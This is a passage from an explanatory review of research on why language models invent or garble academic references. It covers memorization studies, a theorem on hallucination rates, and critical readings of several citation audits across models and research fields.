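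Earlier studies without web search are closer to Niimi's conditions. Rao and Callison-Burch summarize one by Walters and Wilder (2023), who checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 42 topics in many disciplines. Among references to real works, 94% to 97% of titles were correct. GPT-3.5 got volume, issue or page numbers wrong 34% of the time and dates 22% of the time. GPT-4 got them wrong 13% and 16% of the time, respectively. Titles were again the most accurate part, and GPT-4's dates were slightly less reliable than its other numbers, which gives Niimi some support. But GPT-4 got about 84% of the dates right, so it had clearly learned many of them.

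DOIs, which Niimi did not include, are even harder to recall than page numbers. Chelli and colleagues (2024), also summarized by Rao and Callison-Burch, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard got only 16% to 20% of DOIs right in medical references, against more than 96% of titles and journals. Titles scored high partly because the researchers had already removed references with errors in two of the three fields of title, first author and year. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Boudourides, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, on publication records. Rao and Callison-Burch report that it scored 0.01 out of 1 for DOIs.

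### Mixtures of famous references

Niimi attributes the reference generated for the paper on generative adversarial networks to interference between memories, and it seems to mix details from several famous works. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS in 2014 as "Generative adversarial nets" and again in Communications of the ACM in 2020 as "Generative adversarial networks".

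| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Goodfellow, five co-authors and Bengio | Either version |
| Year | 2023 | The prompt |
| Title, first half | Generative Adversarial Nets | The 2014 version |
| Title, second half | A Review and New Perspectives | A different paper, probably Bengio's 2013 survey |
| Journal | Communications of the ACM | The 2020 version |
| Volume | 66 | The journal's volume for 2023 |
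| Issue and pages | 2, 84–96 | Unknown |

The author list omits Aaron Courville, one of the eight authors, but so does the shortened list that Niimi compared it with. Mixing can explain the title and journal, but the year and volume more likely come from the prompt, so only part of this reference is evidence of interference. Combining two versions of one paper is also a smaller error than borrowing a subtitle from another paper. Mixing is not limited to famous papers, since the invented marketing article also combined parts of several real works.

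Niimi compares the process to a Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory that John Hopfield described in 1982. Its stored patterns are like valleys in a landscape. An incomplete cue, such as half of a pattern, is like a ball that rolls down into the nearest valley, which is the complete pattern. When two patterns are very similar, their valleys can merge, and the network then returns a blend of the two that it never stored.

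A modern form of the network compares the cue with every stored pattern and returns a weighted average of the patterns. Each pattern's weight is proportional to e^(βs), where s is its similarity to the cue and β sets how sharply the network distinguishes between patterns. With β = 10 and two patterns with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the closer one gets 99.8% of the weight, so the network recalls it almost perfectly. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.88, the weights are 55% and 45%, so the network returns a mixture of the two.

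Niimi cites 2021 work by Ramsauer and colleagues showing that attention, the operation that lets a transformer draw on different parts of a text, performs the same kind of calculation. If references were stored like these patterns, two famous papers with similar titles and authors could merge. Niimi offers this as "a conceptual analogy rather than a direct mechanistic proof".

Attention ordinarily compares patterns in the text the model is processing, which is considerably different from retrieving references from trained parameters, as GPT-4.1 had to do here. Ordinary word-by-word prediction could also produce the mixture. After "Generative Adversarial Nets" and a colon, a familiar subtitle from another famous paper is a likely continuation. Niimi's data contain only the finished references, which would look the same under either explanation.

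## How much repetition a model needs before it can recite

Niimi had to use citation counts as a proxy for repetition. Other researchers have measured directly how recall grows with repetition, either by testing models whose training data are public or by writing the training data themselves. Most of these experiments tested recall of text passages, quiz questions or invented biographies, not references.

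### Exact copies

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI had trained them on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. Carlini and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens (words or word fragments) exactly. Fifty tokens come to about 25 words, roughly the length of a short reference. The models always chose the most likely next token.

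Because few passages in a random sample would have had many copies, the researchers grouped passages by number of copies and drew 1,000 from each range, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861. The models rarely recited passages with only a few copies. Above that, the share they recited rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. The share also rose with model size, by about 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

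A model can easily continue some passages, such as number sequences, without having memorized them. To measure how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's recitation came from memory.

The models also recited more when the prompt included more of the passage. The largest model recited 33% of passages after 50 tokens and 65% after 450. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an even steeper, almost exponential rise with prompt length, especially in larger models. Someone who asks for papers on a topic supplies only a few words, and perhaps none from the reference itself. A model could fail this request even though it would complete the same reference if given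 the authors and half the title.

A passage can also have several genuine continuations. Among passages with 100 copies, only 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data. The equivalent in a reference would be to start with one paper's authors and finish with the details of another paper by the same people.

### Facts in different words

A model can answer a factual question correctly without reciting any particular sentence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on quiz questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For example, a document was relevant to the question of where Dante was born if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about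 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. That is an average gain of around 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents.

Counts of relevant documents overstate how often the training data contain the answer. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 such documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some of it.

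Two further tests suggest that repetition itself improves recall. In the first, people who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that models don't do poorly on these questions simply because they are harder. In the second, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted all documents relevant to selected questions, and trained a new model on the remaining 70% of the data. The new model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that had lost few, because the original model had seldom answered those correctly. Unlike this experiment, Niimi's correlation cannot establish cause.

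When Dante and Florence appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about either one did not predict accuracy. If references work the same way, texts that mention a paper without its page numbers won't help a model learn those numbers.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled repetition completely by generating biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on these texts and counted exposures, the number of times a model processes a fact during training. If a fact occurs in 40 differently worded biographies and the model processes each one 25 times, the fact has 1,000 exposures.

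Allen-Zhu and Li measured the stored knowledge in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a birth date in their data takes about 16. The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 with 100 exposures. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the equivalent of roughly 4.2 million people's details after 1,000 exposures and 2.1 million after 100, ignoring the space needed for names.

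After 100 exposures, a model that is large enough for the amount of data learns nearly all the facts, not half of them. More repetition doesn't let a model store everything if it is too small. The number of exposures a model needs therefore depends partly on how much else it has to learn.

More recent estimates of capacity are higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range and cites a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues that estimates about 3.6. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorize until their capacity is full. These results don't change the finding that a model stores less after fewer exposures.

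A rough calculation suggests that limited storage capacity alone doesn't prevent models from storing obscure references. If each reference contains 200 bits that a model could not predict, the 58 million items in Nature's count of the Web of Science would need 11.6 billion bits, which would fit into 5.8 billion parameters at 2 bits each. Many current models are far larger, but they also have to store everything else in their training data, and most of these references are repeated far fewer than 1,000 times.

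Variety in wording also matters. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on only one version of each biography could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it. Bibliographies repeat references in a few fixed formats, so a model might learn to complete a reference without being able to name the paper when asked about its topic.

### References missing from the training data

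Some references never occur in the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also contains a theorem that connects such errors to facts that occur exactly once. It gives a minimum error rate for a base model, which is a model that has been pretrained but has had no further training as a chatbot:

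error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the total number of times facts of a given kind are stated in the training data. The singleton rate, s, is the number of facts stated exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training data. The inequality holds with probability at least 99%.

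Suppose the training data contain a billion printed references, 50 million of them to works referenced only once. Then s is 5%. There are so many possible wrong references that 2/E is practically zero, and the third term is 0.5%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero and the error rate is at least 4.5%. If there were only a million references and s were still 5%, the third term would be 11.8%, and the lower bound would be negative and therefore uninformative.

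The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of things seen only once. If 5% of the references in a large sample are to works cited only once in it, about 5% of further references from the same source will be to works outside the sample. The model has learned nothing about those works. To be well calibrated, it must still answer with specific references about as often as they appear in its training data, and its guesses will almost always be wrong.

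The unavoidable errors are therefore about works missing from the training data, not works that appear in it once. The theorem also has an upper limit, based on a procedure that remembers every fact it has seen, even once. In theory, a model could recall every paper cited only once. The results for GPT-Neo suggest that real models rarely do, which is a limit on how well they learn.

The theorem has several conditions that matter for references:

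- The facts must be arbitrary. Page numbers come close to this, but titles are partly predictable.
- People must ask about facts in the same proportions as the training data state them. Much-cited papers take up a large share of printed references. If people ask about obscure papers more often than that, the error rate could be far above 4.5%.
- The model must be well calibrated. One that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure can avoid errors, but it is then no longer calibrated in the required sense.

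Further training often changes calibration, so the minimum does not automatically apply to chatbots. Kalai and colleagues argue that another reason chatbots keep guessing is that most popular tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

A model's ability to recite the reference to a paper that is hardly ever cited depends mainly on whether the training data include that reference at all. The reference to an uncited paper may appear only on the publisher's website and in a few databases. If the training data include none of these pages, a larger model trained on the same data could not recite the reference either.

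### A test with 549 papers

Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, tested what models remember about real papers and proposed using this memory to measure research impact. They selected 549 computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024, mostly at random within seven citation ranges, from no citations to 500 or more. They added 31 papers from leading conferences and some preprints. The study avoids the main problem with Niimi's sample because the researchers, rather than a model, chose the papers.

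Shen and colleagues had 17 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each answer 10,180 multiple-choice questions about papers' titles, authors, methods and venues. They scored each paper based on the share of correct answers and compared the score with its citation count in May 2026. The rank correlation was 0.15, which is unlikely to be due to chance but accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ranks.

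Shen and colleagues break down the results by citation count for Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the highest correlation. It answered 32.3% of questions correctly for uncited papers, 31.9% for papers with one to four citations, and 41.9% for papers with at least 500. Scores rose steadily from the one-to-four group to the top group. This is evidence for a gradual increase, but the top group spans 500 to 1,674 citations, so a jump at 1,248 would not show.

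Answering the questions is also much easier than writing a reference. Each question had four or five options, so guessing would give 20% to 25% correct. The example title question includes the title that the model is supposed to identify. If all the title questions had this form, 27% of the test measured reading rather than memory.

The author questions have a less obvious flaw, which is that their wrong options were prominent researchers in the same field. A model that always picked the most famous name would tend to be right about papers by famous authors and wrong about the rest, without remembering any of the papers. Papers by famous authors probably have more citations, which could partly explain why the author questions distinguished most clearly between highly cited and rarely cited papers.

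The results by year make it less clear that citation counts reflect repetition in the training data. The correlation was 0.19 for papers from 2024 but only 0.06 for those from 2023, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the 2024 papers had at most two citations when the models' training data ended, so later citations cannot have added copies of their references to that data. Shen and colleagues suggest that early attention, for example to well-known authors, leads to both more text about a paper and more citations later. With 134 papers from 2024, however, the difference between the two years could easily be due to chance.

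Larger models did not show higher correlations. This is consistent with the finding that they memorize more, since a model that had memorized all 549 papers equally well would have a correlation of zero. Two of the models declined to answer more than 97% of the questions, which made their scores nearly useless.

### Gradual averages and sudden changes

On average, recall of both exact passages and quiz answers rises gradually with repetition, with no sudden jump from failure to near-perfect recall in either set of results. However, averages can hide such thresholds. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, also warn that common ways of evaluating models obscure how they handle rare facts.

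A model might start to recite each reference at a definite number of copies, with this threshold varying between references. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 10 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, the model will recite a third of references with 100 copies and two thirds of those with 1,000. The share recited then rises in a straight line on that scale, even though each reference has a threshold. Thresholds like these probably occur when a model always picks the most likely token, because its output changes as soon as the right token becomes the most likely.

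A gradual improvement can look like a jump if only perfect answers count. The probability of reproducing 50 tokens is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token given the ones before it. If each is 95%, the model gets the whole text right 8% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time. So a sharp rise in perfect references wouldn't prove that the model had switched from composing references to recalling them.

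The best evidence for something like a threshold comes from another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li. They mixed the biographies with junk text, so that only one token in eight came from the biographies. The table shows how much knowledge from the biographies the models could store, as a percentage of what they stored after 100 exposures without junk.

| Exposures to each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
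|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 300 | 33% |
| 600 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 77% |

Storage rises from 5% to 77% as exposures increase tenfold, which is far steeper than Niimi's fitted curve. Real training data contain much irrelevant text, so fairly steep rises may occur there too. But the number of exposures needed for the rise can vary. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, the models stored about 50% after 100 exposures instead of 5%. Any comparable rise for references would probably also depend on the surrounding text.

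A high number of copies does not guarantee recall. Carlini and colleagues found passages with thousands of copies that the 6-billion-parameter model did not recite exactly, often because of differences in unimportant characters. It did recite some rare passages that were easy to complete. In a separate test with Google's T5 models, which fill in missing words, passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to complete than passages with 159 to 196. Most passages in the less repeated group were mainly blank space.

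### From citations to exposures

Even if there were a threshold in exposures, one could not infer it from a citation count. Niimi's upper figure of 1,248 citations is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's 1,000 exposures only by coincidence. The next table converts 1,248 citations into exposures under three sets of assumptions, using percentages and multipliers invented for illustration.

| | Low | Middle | High |
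|---|---|---|---|
| Citations made before the training data end | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Citing papers included in the training data | 15% | 40% | 80% |
| Copies of each citing paper | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Times the model processes each copy | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Exposures to the reference | about 94 | about 1,050 | about 10,800 |

The highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest. Under the same assumptions, Niimi's lower figure of 90 citations corresponds to between 7 and 780 exposures. A paper with 90 citations in an open-access field could therefore have more exposures than one with 1,248 citations in a field where most journals are paywalled.

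The calculation also leaves out web pages, databases and the paper itself, all of which may add exposures, and it treats the reference as a single unit, although many texts repeat only part of it.

Developers often remove repeated text before training, which further weakens the link between how often a paper is cited and whether a model can recite its reference. Carlini and colleagues tested a model whose developers had deleted repeated strings of 50 tokens. It recited 1.2% of the passages that originally had fewer than 35 copies, while a model trained on the full data recited 3.6%. This kind of filter could remove a long reference that many papers print in the same style, but leave a short one untouched.

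"A hundred repetitions" does not mean the same thing in every experiment either.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Result at about 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, GPT-Neo 2.7B | Exact copies of a passage | Recited 53.6% after a prompt of 150 tokens |
| Carlini and colleagues, T5 3B | Exact copies of a passage | Filled in all missing words in 3.5% |
| Kandpal and colleagues, BLOOM-176B | Documents that mention both question and answer | Answered between 25% and 55% correctly |
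| Allen-Zhu and Li, no junk text | Exposures to a fact in any wording | Stored half as much as after 1,000 exposures |

Frequency rankings probably carry over from one corpus to another better than exact counts do. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for the same quiz questions in five large corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. If the same is true of references, a paper that is common in one corpus will be common in most others, even though the number of copies differs widely. Citation counts can therefore be a good guide to which of two references a model is more likely to recite correctly, even if they don't reliably show whether it can recite either one.

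### Why a cut-off would move

A larger model needs less repetition to reach the same level of recall, so any cut-off should fall as models grow. Smith and colleagues' results for the Llama models fit this. But recall of rare facts improves slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that matching human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, and it assumes that the training data stay the same.

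A model's training data can matter more than its size. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models from Meta whose training data overlapped with the Pile. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters recited a smaller share of passages from the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million, despite being more than 500 times as large. Meta had removed duplicates and changed the mix of sources, and Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell which mattered more. A citation cut-off measured in one of these models would have been badly wrong for the other.

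Design choices matter most for facts that are only moderately common. Allen-Zhu and Li found almost no difference between the GPT-2 and LLaMA designs when a model had seen each fact 1,000 times, but at 100 exposures GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much knowledge as LLaMA. Compression after training can also reduce the knowledge a model stores. Developers often store each parameter with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. Going from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on stored knowledge, but going down to 4 cut it by more than half. A heavily compressed version of a model could therefore recall fewer references than the original, even with the same number of parameters and the same training data.

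## Ten models and four research fields

If training data and design can matter more than size, results from GPT-4.1 alone are weak evidence about other models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared 69,557 references from ten models by six developers, on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedical research, and language processing and AI. Naser left out the largest models, so the results describe small and mid-sized ones.

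For each topic, Naser asked every model for the "most important and influential" papers and, separately, for the most significant advances of 2020 to 2025. Naser ran each request three times. The instructions asked for at least eight papers and told the models to cite only papers they were confident exist. A program then searched for each reference in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and Naser counted it as a hallucination if no database held a close enough match. "Unmatched" is more accurate, because the program could not distinguish invented references from badly garbled ones or from real papers missing from the databases.

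In the main results, the unmatched share ranges from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures depend heavily on what Naser accepted as a match.

### What counts as a match

The program gave each reference a score from 0 to 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each of the three components runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The main results use a strict rule requiring a score of at least 80. Naser also calculated the rates under a lenient rule requiring at least 65.

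| Model | References | Unmatched, strict | Unmatched, lenient | Median citations of matched papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% | 1,036 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% | 1,133 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 668 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% | 630 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 359 |
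| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% | 731 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% | 743 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% | 675 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 362 |
| All models | 69,557 | 41.7% | 17.4% | |

The lenient rule cuts the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, so more than half of the "hallucinations" are near matches that scored between 65 and 79. Only 2.5% of all references scored below 30, which Naser takes to mean no resemblance to any real publication. Under the lenient rule, the worst model's rate is 2.6 times the best model's, down from five times. Llama 4 Maverick moves from fourth place to second, and Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth to last.

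Even the lenient rule rejects some references that clearly describe real papers. If a model gave the right authors and year for "Switch Transformers" but left out the subtitle, the reference would contain only 2 of the full title's 12 words and would score 50. GPT-4.1's reference to the survey on self-supervised learning, in which only the title was right, would score 60. Niimi counted that reference as a garbled version of a real one, but Naser's program would count it as a hallucination.

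The rule can also be too generous. A reference with the right title and year scores 80 even if every author is wrong. Venue, volume, pages and DOI don't affect the score, so a match shows that a paper exists but doesn't show that the reference is accurate.

To test the program, Naser had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, search the web for 225 of the references. It confirmed all 75 that had passed the strict rule, 71 of 75 that had passed only the lenient rule, and 8 of 75 that had failed both. If these proportions hold for the whole sample, about 17% of the references have no real counterpart. This estimate is rough because the samples were small and a language model did the checking.

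Matching rules that give weight to authors tend to leave more references unmatched. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) collected about 12,000 references per model, written from memory, on 50 computing topics. It found that author names were the least accurate of five parts of a reference in every model. A rule that compares only titles would miss these errors. Published rates of invented references range from 18% to 95%, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these figures are hard to compare because prompts, research fields and definitions differ.

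### References copied from a list

Under the strict rule, 74.1% of references were unmatched when Naser asked for recent work and 55.0% for the most important ("seminal") papers. Both rates are higher than the overall rate of 41.7%, which is impossible if the total contains only these two groups, because an average cannot be lower than all of its parts.

The missing part probably comes from a different task, in which Naser gave the models a list of papers on a topic and asked them to pick the five most relevant. Naser does not report results by task, but judging by the number of responses, the total probably includes these picks. Each model gave 1,515 responses. Of these, 606 answered the open requests (101 topics, two kinds of request, three runs) and 303 belonged to a control condition without references, which leaves 606 for the lists. A model that named eight papers per open request and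 picked five from every list would produce 7,878 references. GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 all came within 2% of that number.

If this reconstruction is right, the models copied about 30,000 of the 69,557 references from lists. The overall rate of 41.7% would then understate how often references from memory failed the strict rule, and the true rate would be between 55% and 74%. The published test statistic for the difference between recent and seminal requests does not fit this reconstruction. It implies about 23,000 references if the two groups were equally large, but about 39,000 should remain after removing the lists. Naser may have used a smaller subset for that comparison.

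### GPT-5 mini's low error rate

GPT-5 mini had the lowest share of unmatched references, and its matched papers had a median of 1,036 citations, the second highest of the ten models. It gave fewer than half as many references as most of the other models. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained it to cite only when it is confident. A model that left out every paper it had memorized poorly would give fewer references, make fewer errors and cite mostly highly cited papers.

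GPT-5 mini may have done well because it copied most of its references from the lists. If it picked five papers from each of the 606 lists, 3,030 of its 3,555 references were copies and it wrote only 525 from memory, an average of less than one for each request for at least eight. It may have declined most of the open requests, or a length limit may have cut off its answers.

GPT-5 nano, a smaller version, also gave few references. Of the distinct titles the two models gave, 54% came from both, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models. Shared training or copying from the same lists could explain some of this overlap.

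Results for the full-sized GPT-5 also cast doubt on the idea that GPT-5 mini has an unusually good memory. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and counted a reference as valid if its title was more than 90% similar to a real one. Without web search, 42.5% of GPT-5's references were invalid. Larger models usually recall more, so GPT-5 mini should do worse than that, not almost four times better.

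GPT-5 mini's accuracy from memory is unknown. It wrote 525 references from memory and had 406 unmatched references in total. If all the papers it copied from lists matched, 77% of its references from memory were unmatched. If some copied papers failed to match, that share is lower. Some of GPT-5 nano's copied papers must have failed to match if it also picked five papers from every list, because it had 767 unmatched references and would have written only 263 from memory.

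### Why the matched papers are so famous

The median citation count of matched papers ranges from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,130 for GPT-5 nano. Naser puts the medians for the four fields at 50 to 100 and concludes that models favour highly cited work.

But Naser had asked for important and influential papers. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) made the same request of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and used citation counts to measure the articles' influence, so a high count meant that the model had done what it was asked. Naser's medians also include any papers copied from lists and exclude unmatched references, so the recall effect could have raised them too. Comparing the models' references with what human authors cite in the same place would be more informative than comparing them with the typical paper in a field.

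Some evidence suggests that the models also differ in which papers they choose. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the lowest median citation counts, at about 360, and the highest unmatched shares under the lenient rule. If all ten models had named the same papers, the ones with the worst recall should have lost mostly obscure papers and ended up with higher medians. These two have the lowest medians instead, so they probably named more obscure papers to begin with. That could also explain part of the decline from Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5, in which the unmatched share rose by 8 points under the strict rule and the median fell from 743 citations to 362.

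### Research fields and familiar topics

The share of unmatched references was lowest in language processing and AI, at 26.6%. It was 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this to the training data, since structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Consistent with this, 77% to 92% of each model's matched papers were free to read, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature overall.

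These field rates use the strict rule and seem to include the lists, so they are better evidence for how the fields rank than for the rate in each field. Four fields are also too few to show which of the many differences between them matters most.

The share of invalid references varies widely even within one discipline. Xu and colleagues found that the average across their 13 models ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. The average for AI was 57.3%, twice that for computational linguistics, although Naser treats language processing and AI as a single field. The best model overall, DeepSeek V3.1, had 2.6% invalid references in computer vision but 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. These figures combine runs with and without web search, which made little difference for most models.

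In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues kept the discipline the same and varied how well known the topic was. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general and one about digital treatments. They asked for at least 20 references per review, preferably from the last ten years. They searched for all 176 references by hand.

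| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, digital treatments | Invented, both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The large difference between depression and the other two disorders fits the amount of research available on each. Linardon and colleagues mention more than 100 clinical trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Asking for 20 recent references on a topic with so few trials may itself lead a model to invent some.

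But a narrower topic did not always lead to a higher rate of invented references. For body dysmorphic disorder, the rate was lower in the review of digital treatments than in the general review. Each cell of the table comes from a single review, so one unusually good or bad answer could explain such reversals.

References to real works were also less accurate for the least familiar disorder. GPT-4o got every detail right in 41 of 64 real references on depression, 26 of 43 on binge eating disorder and 10 of 34 on body dysmorphic disorder. The study's abstract gives 20 of 34 for body dysmorphic disorder, but only 10 fits the study's table and its test statistic.

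Linardon and colleagues did not look up citation counts, so their results show that GPT-4o did better on a familiar topic, but not whether it did better on the more-cited papers within a topic.

### How the request affects the references

All ten models in Naser's audit produced a higher share of unmatched references when asked for recent papers than when asked for seminal ones. The increase ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5 mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Some recent papers may have appeared after a model's training data ended. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a paper's age from that of its fame, because the seminal request was for influential papers and the recent one limited the years.

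Xu and colleagues found an even stronger relation with the references' dates. The share of invalid references rose from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.8% among those dated 2025. However, when a model invents a reference, it also invents the date. If models tend to give invented papers recent dates, as GPT-4.1 did with its garbled references, the share of invalid references will be high for recent years even if the models recall real recent papers fairly well.

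In the control condition, Naser told the models not to cite specific papers or authors, and they produced no references in 3,030 responses. Naser also concludes from this that models invent references only when someone asks for them, but the result doesn't show what the models would have done without that instruction.

Stricter citation requirements seem to make models more likely to invent references. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while documents written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. An average of nine documents per system is too few to show much about differences between the systems.

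Niimi's 1,000-reference experiment with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also set a strict condition, accepting only journal articles. Niimi suggests that a model often cannot meet such conditions just by reproducing what it has memorized. If the paper it has memorized best on a topic is a conference paper, it has to name an article it has memorized less well or present the conference paper as a journal article.

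Both models still invented references, but they received a different request than GPT-4.1 did, so the experiment can't show whether models now invent references less often. Developers have since released several more models, which may perform differently.

### Agreement between models and repetition across runs

Naser proposes two ways to find real references without searching a database. One is to ask several models the same question and keep the titles that at least three of them name. The other is to ask one model three times and keep the titles that appear at least twice. Both assume that models repeat a real paper's title because it appears in their training data, whereas an invented title can differ each time.

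| Number of models that named the title | Share matched in the databases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

Elsewhere Naser gives the share for three models as 95.6%. The two figures are compatible if 91.8% refers to exactly three models and 95.6% to three or more. The share rises with repetition, from 28.6% for titles that appeared in one of three runs to 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two.

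Naser describes agreement among three models as a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model. This exaggerates the benefit because the baseline includes only titles that no other model named, while someone who uses one model also gets titles that other models would have confirmed. Across all ten models, 58.3% of references passed the strict rule, so the improvement over an average model is closer to 1.6-fold.

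The lists may have inflated these results further. If several models picked a paper from the same list, or one model picked it in several runs, the answers agreed on a real title because Naser had supplied it. Naser would have to repeat both analyses using only the references from memory to show how well the checks work without the lists.

Xu and colleagues provide separate evidence for the repetition check. They measured stability as 1 minus the ratio of different titles to total references. A model that gave 120 references over several runs but only 60 different titles would score 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones, and valid references were more stable in all 13 models.

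This evidence has a similar weakness. The titles that recurred most included famous papers such as "U-Net" and "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", but also a specialized paper on traffic engineering for satellite networks. The prompt contained example papers, and Xu and colleagues found that Grok 4 assembled most of its references on AI from them. The satellite paper may have recurred for the same reason.

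Both checks are likely to discard real papers that are little known. Suppose a model names a famous paper in 80% of runs and an obscure one in 20%. A repetition check that keeps papers named in at least two of three runs would keep the famous paper about 90% of the time and the obscure one about 10%. Even when the obscure paper appears in at least one of the three runs, the check discards it 79% of the time. Requiring agreement between models is also likely to discard a real paper if each model is unlikely to name it.

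In Naser's data, about one in six of the titles that only one model named were real, and more than a quarter of the titles that appeared in only one run were real. The checks would have removed all of these real papers. Naser did not compare their citation counts with those of the papers that passed, so nobody has yet measured how much the checks favour famous papers.

A working DOI is not enough to show that a reference is real. In Linardon and colleagues' reviews, 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented references led to real but unrelated articles. Searching for the title in a database avoids this problem as long as the database covers the field.

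Asking a model whether a reference is real works even less well. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with web search switched on. On average, the models judged only 38% of the references correctly. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting all the invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

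## GPT-4 fills in the missing citations of 166 papers

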